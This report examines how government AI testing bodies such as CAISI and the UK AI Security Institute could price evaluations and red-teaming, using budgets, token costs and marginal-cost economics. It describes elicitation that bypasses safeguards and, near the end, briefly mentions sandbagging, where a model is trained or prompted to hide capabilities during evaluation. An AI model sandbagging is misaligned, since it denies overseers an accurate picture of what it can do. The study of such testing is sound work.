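# Pricing government-run AI safety testing and red-team access

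## Who runs government AI testing and who pays for it now

Government AI testers check whether advanced AI models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, and whether the developers' safeguards withstand deliberate abuse. Britain and the United States set up the first offices for this work in 2023, and other governments followed.

Government AI testing consists mostly of evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of chemistry questions with a marking scheme, or a mock computer network that the model has to break into. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. For example, an evaluator might measure how well a model can answer questions about pathogens, while a red-teamer might try to get it to answer them despite its safeguards.

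Taxpayers currently pay most of the cost of government AI testing. Developers provide access to their models, and neither the American nor the British testing body gives a price for a test in its published descriptions of the work. Supporters of the American office think it needs several times its current budget. Developer fees are one possible source of the money, and the draft Great American AI Act already contains a fee clause.

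### The testing bodies

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about it still use the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and checking foreign systems for backdoors. Its priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

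In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Similar partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said these were continuing under updated memoranda.

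CAISI's position has weakened since the summer. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By November it had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The halt may not be total, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. This matters for pricing because the public gets less for its money when test results stay secret.

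The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the larger body. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, describes several testing techniques. Automated question sets and agent tasks (in which the model works through a long job with software tools) are quick and broad. Expert red-teaming goes deeper but takes more labour. In human uplift studies, researchers compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search.

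AISI arranged these techniques in three tiers, as a pilot:

- Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard testing adds manual work and some expert red-teaming, and takes one to two weeks.
- Elevated testing brings in full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next tier. AISI also wrote Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. It funds outside researchers through grant programmes such as the Alignment Project.

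Transformer points out that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may mean that CAISI finds less, but it concentrates on national security and its agreements provide for classified testing, so some of its findings would never appear in a public document.

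Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require a developer to give access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, either to check the developer's compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work and can fine a developer that refuses access. The article sets no charge for the evaluation.

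Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit the authority set up, publish Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for running benchmarks and red-team attacks on language models. Users pay no licence fee but must supply the model and computing power.

### Who wants a test, and of whose model

CAISI's agreements serve developers that want their own models tested. These developers already have the model and can provide a version with the safeguards switched off. They go to a testing body for skilled testers, questions the model has not seen in training, and knowledge of weapons and hostile actors that governments do not make public.

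An outside researcher, such as a university chemist or a security specialist, may have a good test but no model to run it on, or only the public version, whose safeguards make it hard to measure what the model can do without them. The US government offers these researchers less. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements. There is also a consortium, but NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limits membership to organisations with something to contribute, which excludes individuals.

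The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a newer NIST programme separate from CAISI, serves both users in a limited way. NIST (2026) launched it in July as a sealed testbed where models are tested on data they cannot have trained on. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. Data providers submit a dataset and a task, and receive measurements of how leading models perform on it. A researcher can therefore learn how another company's model performs without having access to it. AITE is small so far. It opened with results from a single model and three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video events. None of the tests concerns dangerous capabilities.

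Some government tests have no customer. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are both open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the files needed to run them, so CAISI needed no agreement with the developers. It tested them because the US government wanted to know what they could do. CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. Developer fees would bring in nothing for either kind of work, so a budget built on fees would need another source of money for it.

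### What there is to charge for

An invoice for an AI test could include the tester's work, use of the model, and computing or secure facilities. These are often bundled, but it helps to separate them because a different party may provide each one.

In government testing, the public body supplies the tester's work, which is the time people spend choosing the tests, running them, attacking the safeguards and reading through the results.

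The developer usually controls use of the model. Most commercial models run on the developer's own machines, and customers reach them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one computer program send requests to another. The developer measures this use in tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes, and charges ordinary customers per million tokens. A tester who sends a model hundreds of thousands of questions, or runs it many times on a long task, would be charged the same way unless the developer waived the fee. Some developers do waive it for private evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has received free credits.

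The remaining costs are computing and secure facilities. When a developer hosts the model, its machines do most of the computing, and the token price covers the cost. With an open-weight model, the tester pays the developer nothing to use the model but has to provide the hardware to run it. Classified work also requires secure rooms, secure networks and cleared staff, which a commercial cloud account does not include.

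Subsidizing one item does little for a user who needs a different one. Free testing by government staff is very useful to a developer with a finished model, but a researcher with their own test may need only tokens and a waiver of the safeguards. No government office can grant that waiver without the developer's consent.

### Present terms

NIST announced the May agreements without stating a fee, and CAISI's page lists none. According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure the underlying capabilities. In its announcement, NIST does not mention either side paying the other for this, and does not say whether the agreements address the cost of tokens, staff or secure facilities. Later in May, the Department of Commerce removed a section of its website about the three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

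The announcement shows that CAISI's budget understates what the government spends on testing, because the salaries of evaluators from other agencies come out of other budgets. These evaluators may take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government that CAISI convenes.

NIST expects members of its consortium to contribute in kind, with technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure support, and space for workshops. Its application page mentions no membership fee. After passing NIST's screening, each organisation signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. It must name every person who helps with the research, even informally. Members may describe their role in public only in wording set by NIST, and must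 send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A university group that wants to criticise government testing would find that condition a greater burden than a modest fee.

CAISI has separate CRADAs with individual partners. Under one of them, Scale AI, a company that builds testing and evaluation infrastructure, produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* does not report what the work cost or who paid for it. According to NIST, another agreement, with the non-profit OpenMined, concerns software for running evaluations without the developer and the owner of the test data having to show each other their material. If the software works, it would lower one of the obstacles that keep outside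 researchers from testing commercial models.

Of the government testing programs, AITE comes closest to being open to all. Anyone who accepts its rules may take part, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* states no price. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In these early phases, it chooses datasets that are easiest to add and likely to matter most. NIST publishes the scores under the model's name, so developers give up control over how their results become public. For some companies, that will be the main drawback of taking part.

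In its account of its methods, the AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't mention charging developers either. It says independent testing gives companies feedback on their safeguards, warns governments of new capabilities, and gives the public a check on what companies claim. AISI staff also wrote that the science was too young for a test to certify that a system is safe. Developers cannot yet buy government safety certification, which limits what they would pay for testing.

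### Budgets, staff and the cost of being ready

Three economic terms describe the finances of government AI testing, and a town swimming pool illustrates them. Suppose the pool costs $300,000 a year to heat, staff and repair, however many people come. This is its fixed cost. Each extra swim adds 50 cents for hot showers and cleaning, which is the marginal cost. If the town sells 60,000 swims a year at 50 cents each, it takes in $30,000 against a total cost of $330,000, leaving a deficit of $300,000. The price is fair in the sense that each swimmer covers the cost of their own visit, but the pool will close unless someone else covers the deficit.

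A testing body has a similar cost structure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the duties that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI at $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. The larger sum is mostly fixed cost, and the smaller one includes some fixed cost because it covers analysts who follow the field whether or not a developer brings in a model.

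IFP expects a test suite to last for many years before it needs a major update, which looks optimistic. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn tests that circulate widely, which is why DualChem's questions had to be new and stay out of circulation. If suites become outdated faster than IFP assumes, the fixed cost recurs every year or two.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A figure of $15 million is also in use, which adds half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI can count on until Congress sets a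 new budget.

The two published comparisons with Britain use different figures for CAISI's funding but imply similar budgets for AISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer put AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

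| Yearly sum | What it would pay for, or has paid for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | FedScoop |
| About $15 million | CAISI in fiscal 2026, with its share of the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | CAISI under H.R. 9363, a bill to write it into law | FedScoop |
| $26 million | A limited CAISI, with basic evaluations and standards | IFP |
| $27 million | The president's request for CAISI, fiscal 2027 | IFP |
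| About $80–90 million | AISI, worked out from the two ratios | ABC News, Transformer |
| $84 million | A CAISI able to carry out all its tasks | IFP |
| $100 million | CAISI under the draft Great American AI Act | Transformer |

The estimates of need come from people who want CAISI to grow. IFP is campaigning for more money, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, sponsors H.R. 9363. But IFP checked its staffing figures against AISI's, and AISI's budget shows that a government can put about this much money to use in such a body. The bills in the table would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

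Dividing CAISI's budget by its 40-odd evaluations would give a poor estimate of the cost of a test. The evaluations took place over more than one budget year, the budget also pays for standards and international work, and NIST does not define what it counts as one evaluation. Under AISI's tiers, a test can be a few days of automated questions or several weeks of attacks by experts.

Some money could come from agencies that use CAISI's evaluations, without a new charge on developers. The Economy Act lets one federal agency pay another for services, so other agencies can buy evaluation work from CAISI, though IFP regards this as a stopgap too small to support even a limited CAISI. IFP favours a NIST foundation, a non-profit that Congress would have to create, through which companies and philanthropies could support CAISI's work.

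Developers are about to start paying private testers. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, 2026), the leading AI companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. If the companies disclose the fees, public bodies will have a market price to compare with their own costs.

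## Working out what a test costs

To set a price, a testing body has to know what one more test would cost it. It can find out by listing everything it spends money on and identifying which items would cost more if another developer brought in a model. Those items are its marginal costs, and the rest are fixed.

### The cost sheet

Most cost items clearly belong to one class or the other while the number of tests is steady, but some switch class when the testing body grows or changes its methods.

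| Item | Usual class | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and refreshing test suites | Fixed | Heavy use exposes the questions and brings the next refresh forward |
| Secure rooms and computers | Fixed | A full facility has to expand before it can take another test |
| Core staff | Fixed | A large rise in tests needs more managers, engineers and security officers |
| Tokens | Marginal | A body that buys its own machines for open-weight models pays the same whether they are busy or idle |
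| Staff time to draw out a model's full ability | Marginal | Tools built for one model can serve the next |
| Outside experts | Marginal | Automatic marking replaces some of their work |
| Human comparison runs | Marginal if they involve the model under test | Results from people working without the model can serve for many models |

Writing a test suite and building the software to run it cost the same whether they are used on one model or forty. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a system that tests AI agents on hundreds of cloud machines at once. Before they built it, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and now it takes hours. They also had to repair the system when developers changed their APIs without warning, so spending continued after the software was finished.

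Suites also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula for how well a question tells the best models apart:

usefulness = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

Ability here means that of the best current models, and φ is a curve that peaks where difficulty and ability match. A question that every model passes, or every model fails, does not help to rank them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models have already seen the question or learned to expect it. As models improve, the body needs harder questions, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a new question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They support this with pay data showing a premium for scarce experts, but do not measure the cost curve.

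The formula fits a body that wants to rank models. A safety tester may only need to know whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability, such as being able to correct a novice's mistakes in a dangerous procedure. Questions set at that level stay useful until nearly every new model answers them correctly.

A public test suite can become less useful within weeks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The solved problems can still test models whose training data ends before the solutions appeared, but later models could have learned the answers. A secret suite should last longer, but a tester who uses a developer's API sends its questions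 to the developer's machines, so each test exposes the questions a little more.

The cost of secure rooms and computers is fixed until they are full. Suppose a secure room costs $1 million a year and can host 10 tests a year. The eleventh test needs a second room, which adds $1 million, and the twelfth adds nothing to the cost of rooms. A body deciding whether to accept one more test this year should count the full $1 million if that test needs a new room. If it plans to grow from 10 tests a year to 100, it can treat rooms as a marginal cost of about $100,000 a test.

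Whether staff costs are fixed or marginal also depends on the period. In any one month, a salaried evaluator costs the same whether busy or idle. Over a year or two, the body can hire more evaluators or let contracts end, so it makes sense to count evaluators' time on a test as a marginal cost. The cost of managers, security officers and the engineers who maintain the software stays fixed until the body grows a lot.

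Evaluators can spend much of their time on a test on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several methods, including rewording the prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, giving it software tools and bypassing its safeguards. A tester who cuts this work short may give a capable model a low score and wrongly conclude that it is safe. Elicitation also uses up test tasks, because AISI keeps the tasks it practises on separate from the tasks it scores.

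Outside experts are expensive enough to limit what a test covers. AISI's red-teamers usually try each scenario only once. Automatic marking can save some expert time, as a comparison of two mathematics projects shows. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes First Proof, a project in which thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each. Every new AI system would need the same effort again. Epoch's benchmark instead requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. People and software translated the problems into Lean once, and a program now marks every attempt.

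Replacing human graders with a program turns a marginal cost into a fixed one, but it also slightly changes what the test measures. For example, a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. A chemist's judgement of whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory is even harder to replace with a program.

Human comparison runs show what a model's score means. For one set of cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A testing body pays for the timing once and can use it for every later model. Each new model needs a new uplift study, although the testing body may be able to reuse results from the group that worked without AI.

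### What published evaluations have cost

Published figures for 2025 and 2026 cover computing costs, mostly tokens, and leave out salaries. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses cost data from their leaderboard to calculate the cost of testing a single agent.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes giving five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with each attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch then gave one of the models, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more attempts with larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports costs for hacking exercises that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with far more tokens or turns than testers usually allow.

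| Exercise | Computing cost | What the money bought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | 21,730 attempts at tasks | Kapoor and colleagues |
| One agent on eight benchmarks | About $800 (median) | One run of each benchmark | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| GPT-6 Astra on 68 mathematics problems | About $20,000 | One attempt at each, two solved | Epoch AI |
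| All of Epoch's Astra attempts on those problems | Over $220,000 | Five problems solved | Epoch AI |
| One AISI cyber run | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | Up to 50 million tokens of work on one task | AISI |
| One Irregular cyber run | Under $1 to nearly $100 | Up to 1,000 turns on one task | AISI |

The two figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are probably too high. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked the logs of 133 runs and found that their recorded cost was 36.5% above the true cost. The software had often logged the same model call twice and counted both in the cost. If the $40,000 total is too high by the same percentage, the true figure is about $29,000. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault but had not recalculated the costs by early November.

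The double counting was uneven. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 showed exactly twice the true number of tokens and 46 showed the right number. One run appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Both prices look reasonable for 50 customer-service tasks, so a testing body that billed developers from such a log would charge some of them double, and neither side would have an obvious reason to query the bill.

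Checking the results takes staff time too. Liu found that the marking software had skipped about half of one agent's attempts on an airline benchmark and recorded them as failures. Kapoor and colleagues paid to run another agent, then had to throw out its results because its instructions contained some of the benchmark's tasks. A cost estimate that assumes every run works the first time will be too low.

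Most of the $220,000 cost of Epoch's tests went on attempts that failed. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but the total cost works out to about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. Epoch made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems and solved none. A safety tester still learns from failures, because they show what a model could not do with a given amount of computing.

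The spending limit also affected the score. Astra solved two problems under the $300 limit. Its solutions to the other three cost $363 to $1,384 each, so it could not have produced them within that limit. Epoch also varied the agent's setup and the number of attempts, so the larger budget may not explain all the extra solutions. Still, a testing body that sets a low limit to save money is likely to miss some of what a model can do.

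AISI found the same problem in cyber testing. About 8% of its tasks went unsolved until it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. A single run costs only about $10 on average, even at the higher limit, but a test needs many runs. For example, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 at the average price, or up to $30,000 if every run cost the maximum.

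AISI has also tested models on mock networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range with a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, and completed the whole attack in three of them. AISI does not give a cost in dollars, but its earlier cyber runs cost at most $60 for 50 million tokens. At that rate, the 10 attempts would cost about $1,200. This estimate is rough because prices differ between models, and it excludes the cost of building the network. The model was still making progress at the token limit, so measuring its full ability would have cost more.

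### Why prices fall while the newest models cost more to test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a fixed score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. They used benchmark results and token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Better algorithms account for the largest part of the fall, about a factor of three, and cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers account for the rest. The estimate is more certain for science and mathematics questions than for software tasks, where there is too little data to rule out no fall at all.

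Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. New models are often larger and reason at much greater length before answering. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if computing becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement in the score takes 100 times as much computing, the best score costs 10 times as much.

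These growth rates are based on only the five to seven models that held the record on each benchmark. Across all the models in the data, the average cost of running the main software benchmark stayed roughly level, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Testing bodies have another reason to expect rising costs: AISI found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than cyber testers usually allow. This may not hold in every field, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest it does not hold for some software tasks.

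Suppose a public body is worried about models reaching a certain level of skill in chemistry. Each year it can check more cheaply whether a small developer's model has reached that level. But finding the limits of the most advanced model, the test governments most want, will probably cost more each year. A budget that applies the falling price of tokens to every test would run short.

At any one time, the cost of a test also varies widely between models. In September 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, while Google charged 10 cents and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same set of questions could therefore cost more than 100 times as much on Claude Opus 4.1 as on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

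### The three costs of a token

A token's list price is what the developer charges ordinary customers. Its supply cost is what the developer gives up to provide it, such as electricity and machine time. The cash the tester pays is a third figure, which is zero if the developer supplies free credits.

Suppose a test uses tokens with a list price of $1,000 and a supply cost of $400. If the testing body pays the list price, it spends $1,000, but society uses up only $400 of resources. The other $600 is a transfer from the body to the developer. If the developer gives credits, the body pays nothing, but the test still uses up $400 of resources, which the developer pays for.

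A test's social cost, which is used to decide whether the test is worth doing, should include the supply cost. The budget should include the cash payment, and the list price matters there only if the government body pays it.

The list price usually has to cover training costs and some profit as well as the cost of running the model. A test does not add to training costs, so that part of the price is not a social cost of the test. The list price is a better guide to the social cost when the developer's machines are running at capacity, because a test then displaces work that a customer would have paid for.

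Outsiders rarely know the supply cost of a commercial model, but a tester could use the price of a similar open-weight model as a rough estimate. Gundlach and colleagues argue that any company with the hardware can offer open-weight models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. However, developers of closed models seldom publish enough detail to show which open-weight model is similar. Gundlach and colleagues left models with a price of zero out of their data because they took those prices to be promotions and a poor guide to the real cost.

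Unreleased models often have no list price when they are tested. Epoch recalculated the cost once the developer had published its prices. A government tester can do the same if it records how many tokens of each kind the test used, including cached input tokens, which developers usually sell at a discount.

A record of token use is worth keeping even when the developer provides the tokens for free, because if the developer stopped, the testing body would have to find the money or run fewer tests. The credits can be large. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR roughly $400,000 in credits for one investigation.

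### The example body

The worked examples from here on use an invented testing body, with made-up round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

The example body runs 40 full tests a year, each one a complete evaluation and red-team exercise on one model. Five large developers request five tests each, and 15 small developers request one each.

| Item | Cost per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
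| Fixed cost | – | $40 million |
| Tokens | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Staff time | $110,000 | $4.4 million |
| Outside experts | $40,000 | $1.6 million |
| Total | $250,000 marginal cost | $50 million |

The average cost is $50 million divided by 40, or $1.25 million a test. That is five times the marginal cost of $250,000, because it includes a share of the test suites, secure rooms and core staff. If one developer withdrew a request, the body would save $250,000 but still have to pay the other $1 million.

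The average cost per test also depends on the number of tests. With 30 tests, the total would be $47.5 million and the average about $1.58 million. With 50, the total would be $52.5 million and the average $1.05 million, as long as the existing rooms and core staff were enough. The marginal cost is $250,000 in each case.

The example body's fixed cost lies between CAISI's budget and AISI's. The token figure would pay for five runs the size of Epoch's $20,000 benchmark run, a plausible amount for a test that covers several dangers and repeats its hardest tasks. The $110,000 staff figure is a guess, and would pay for six evaluators for a month if each costs $220,000 a year with overheads.

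The example assumes that the list price of tokens equals their supply cost and that the body pays that price. The budget cost and the social cost of a test are therefore both $250,000. If developers gave free credits instead, the body would pay $150,000 a test and $46 million a year, but the social cost would not change.

The token cost is the figure most likely to go out of date. If the token cost of testing the newest models tripled in a year, the marginal cost of such a test would rise from $250,000 to $450,000. An 18-fold rise, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range, would bring it to $1.95 million. The body could limit the increase by capping the tokens in each test and accepting a less complete result. A fee based on this year's costs would need regular review.

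## Setting the price of a test and sharing out scarce slots

The example body spends $50 million a year on 40 tests. Charging the average cost of $1.25 million a test would cover this, but it would put off some developers whose tests are worth more than the $250,000 each one adds to the body's costs. Economists usually start from this added cost, called the marginal cost, and then adjust it, mainly for benefits to people other than the buyer and for shortages of staff and rooms.

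### The marginal-cost rule

If v is the most a developer would pay for a test and c is its marginal cost, the test produces a gain of v − c and is worth running when v exceeds c. Developers buy when v is at least as high as the price, so a price of c leads them to buy the tests that are worth their cost and skip the rest. The testing body has to know its own costs but not what a test is worth to each developer.

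Suppose a small developer values a test at $600,000, and running it adds $250,000 to the testing body's costs. At a price of $250,000, the developer buys the test and gains $350,000, while the body covers its extra cost. At $1.25 million, the developer does not buy the test, and the $350,000 gain is lost.

Charging the average cost can also fail to cover the budget. If all 15 small developers drop out, the fixed cost is spread over only 25 tests, and the average rises to $1.85 million. Some of the large developers' less important tests may not be worth that much, and if the developers drop those tests too, the average rises again.

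Hotelling (1990), in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, first published in 1938, argues for pricing at marginal cost. He credits the argument to the engineer Jules Dupuit and uses it to criticise the toll bridges around New York. One more car on an uncrowded bridge costs almost nothing, so a toll mostly keeps away drivers who would have gained from crossing. But pricing at marginal cost leaves the fixed cost unpaid, and Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, recount the dispute between Hotelling, Ronald Coase and others over whether subsidies should cover it.

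The price should follow the cost of the particular test. If a developer supplies the tokens, the example body should charge it only $150,000. The price should also cover wear on secret questions. If the body must replace a $2 million set of questions after every 40 tests, each test adds $50,000 of wear, which raises the marginal cost from $250,000 to $300,000. The example body's figures leave wear out, but a real body should include it, especially if its questions become outdated more from use than from age.

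### Who benefits from a test

A developer benefits when testing lets it fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. A government test may also help the developer win customers. NIST has tested face recognition software for many years, and Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts. After an accident, a developer might use a test record to show a court that it had taken care. But the same record could hurt its case if the developer had known about the flaw and not fixed it.

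Testing also takes up engineers' time and can delay a release, and the developer may worry about what the government will do with the results. In 2026 the US administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and held up OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision about Anthropic, but that may not reassure a cautious company. The value v is what remains after the developer subtracts all these drawbacks.

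Other people benefit if a test prevents a cyberattack on their hospital or bank. According to the AI Security Institute, the science of evaluation also improves when more groups attempt it. The developer earns little or nothing from these benefits, so it has little reason to consider them when deciding whether to buy a test.

Esposito and Zhang model the same problem for companies that produce benchmarks. A company that captures only part of a benchmark's value to society stops investing in quality when another dollar of spending would earn it less than a dollar. If it captures 40%, it stops while another dollar would still produce up to $2.50 of value for society. A developer deciding whether to have its model tested faces a similar choice, except that it chooses yes or no rather than how much to spend.

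How much a test benefits the public depends on what people do with the results. A test that finds a serious flaw helps much less if the developer ignores the flaw, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

### When to charge less than the marginal cost

Let e be the benefit of a test to everyone except the developer and the testing body. The test is worth carrying out if v + e is at least c, which is the same as saying that v is at least c − e. The developer buys if v is at least the price. For a voluntary test, the right price is therefore:

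price = c − e

If a test costs $250,000 to run and benefits outsiders by $100,000, the price should be $150,000. A developer that values the test at $180,000 would refuse to pay the full $250,000, even though the test is worth $280,000 in total. At $150,000, it would buy the test, and society would gain $30,000.

If e is $250,000 or more, the test should be free. This rule leaves out the economic cost of raising the tax money, which is a reason to charge somewhat more. The subsidy is also wasted if the developer would have paid the full price anyway.

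Nobody can measure e precisely, but a testing body can work out how large it would have to be to justify a discount. For example, a free test at the example body breaks even if it lowers the chance of an accident costing outsiders $2.5 billion by one in 10,000. That seems plausible for a leading model with strong cyber or biological capabilities, if the developer acts on what the testers find, but much less plausible for a small update to a weak model. A single discount for every test would therefore be too large for some tests and too small for others.

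A developer may refuse even a free test. Suppose delay and staff time would leave it $100,000 worse off with no fee. If e is $400,000, the test still has a total value of $300,000, more than its cost, but the developer will refuse unless the body pays it at least $100,000 or makes testing less of a burden. The formula gives a price of −$150,000, so the body could reasonably pay up to $150,000.

Delay is probably a larger obstacle than price for leading companies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a model to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14,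 according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm. If a model would earn $10 million in profit in its first month, a 30-day delay could cost its developer up to that much, or 40 times the example body's marginal cost, so the developer would gain far more from a quicker test than from a cheaper one.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies should arguably pay most of the cost of evaluating advanced models, because they stand to gain the most from them. This is a fairness argument for higher charges, based on the profit from the model. But a company that earns billions from a model will still skip a voluntary test if the fee is higher than the test is worth to it. Charging such companies whether or not they ask for a test would satisfy the fairness argument without discouraging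 testing.

### Charging for harm

A model's danger is a weak reason to charge more for testing it, because the harm comes from releasing the model, and a voluntary test gives the developer a chance to reduce that harm.

Suppose releasing a model would cause outsiders an expected $2 million of harm. Adding this to a test's $250,000 price would raise the price to $2.25 million. A developer that values the test at $600,000 would refuse it and could release the model anyway. If it did, the expected harm would still be $2 million, and the developer would have lost a chance to find the model's flaws.

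Suppose developers had to pay a charge equal to a model's expected harm when they released it, whether or not it had been tested. They would then hold back models that would earn less than the charge. If a test helped a developer cut a model's expected harm from $2 million to $1.2 million, and the charge fell to match, the test would be worth an extra $800,000 to the developer. The testing body should leave that reduction in harm out of e, because the lower charge already rewards the developer for it.

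In practice, no one can estimate the harm from a model well enough to set an exact charge. A charge based on test results would also give developers a reason to make their models look harmless. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on sandbagging, which means training or prompting a model to hide particular capabilities during an evaluation. Making developers legally liable for damage would have some of the same effect as a release charge, and no one would have to predict the damage. But liability does less to deter a small company that could not pay for a disaster.

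### Voluntary and compulsory tests

When the law requires a test before release, a developer can avoid the fee only by not releasing the model, so the fee affects which models reach the market and which companies enter the business.

A small developer might expect a profit of $800,000 from a model that does outsiders no harm. If the fee is $250,000, it pays and keeps $550,000. If the fee is $1.25 million, it gives up on the model, and society loses the $550,000. If testing were voluntary, the developer would release the model untested rather than pay the higher fee. A large developer expecting $500 million would pay either fee without changing its plans.

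Because a compulsory fee is in effect a charge on release, it can reasonably include harm that the test does not prevent:

fee = marginal cost + remaining harm − outside benefits

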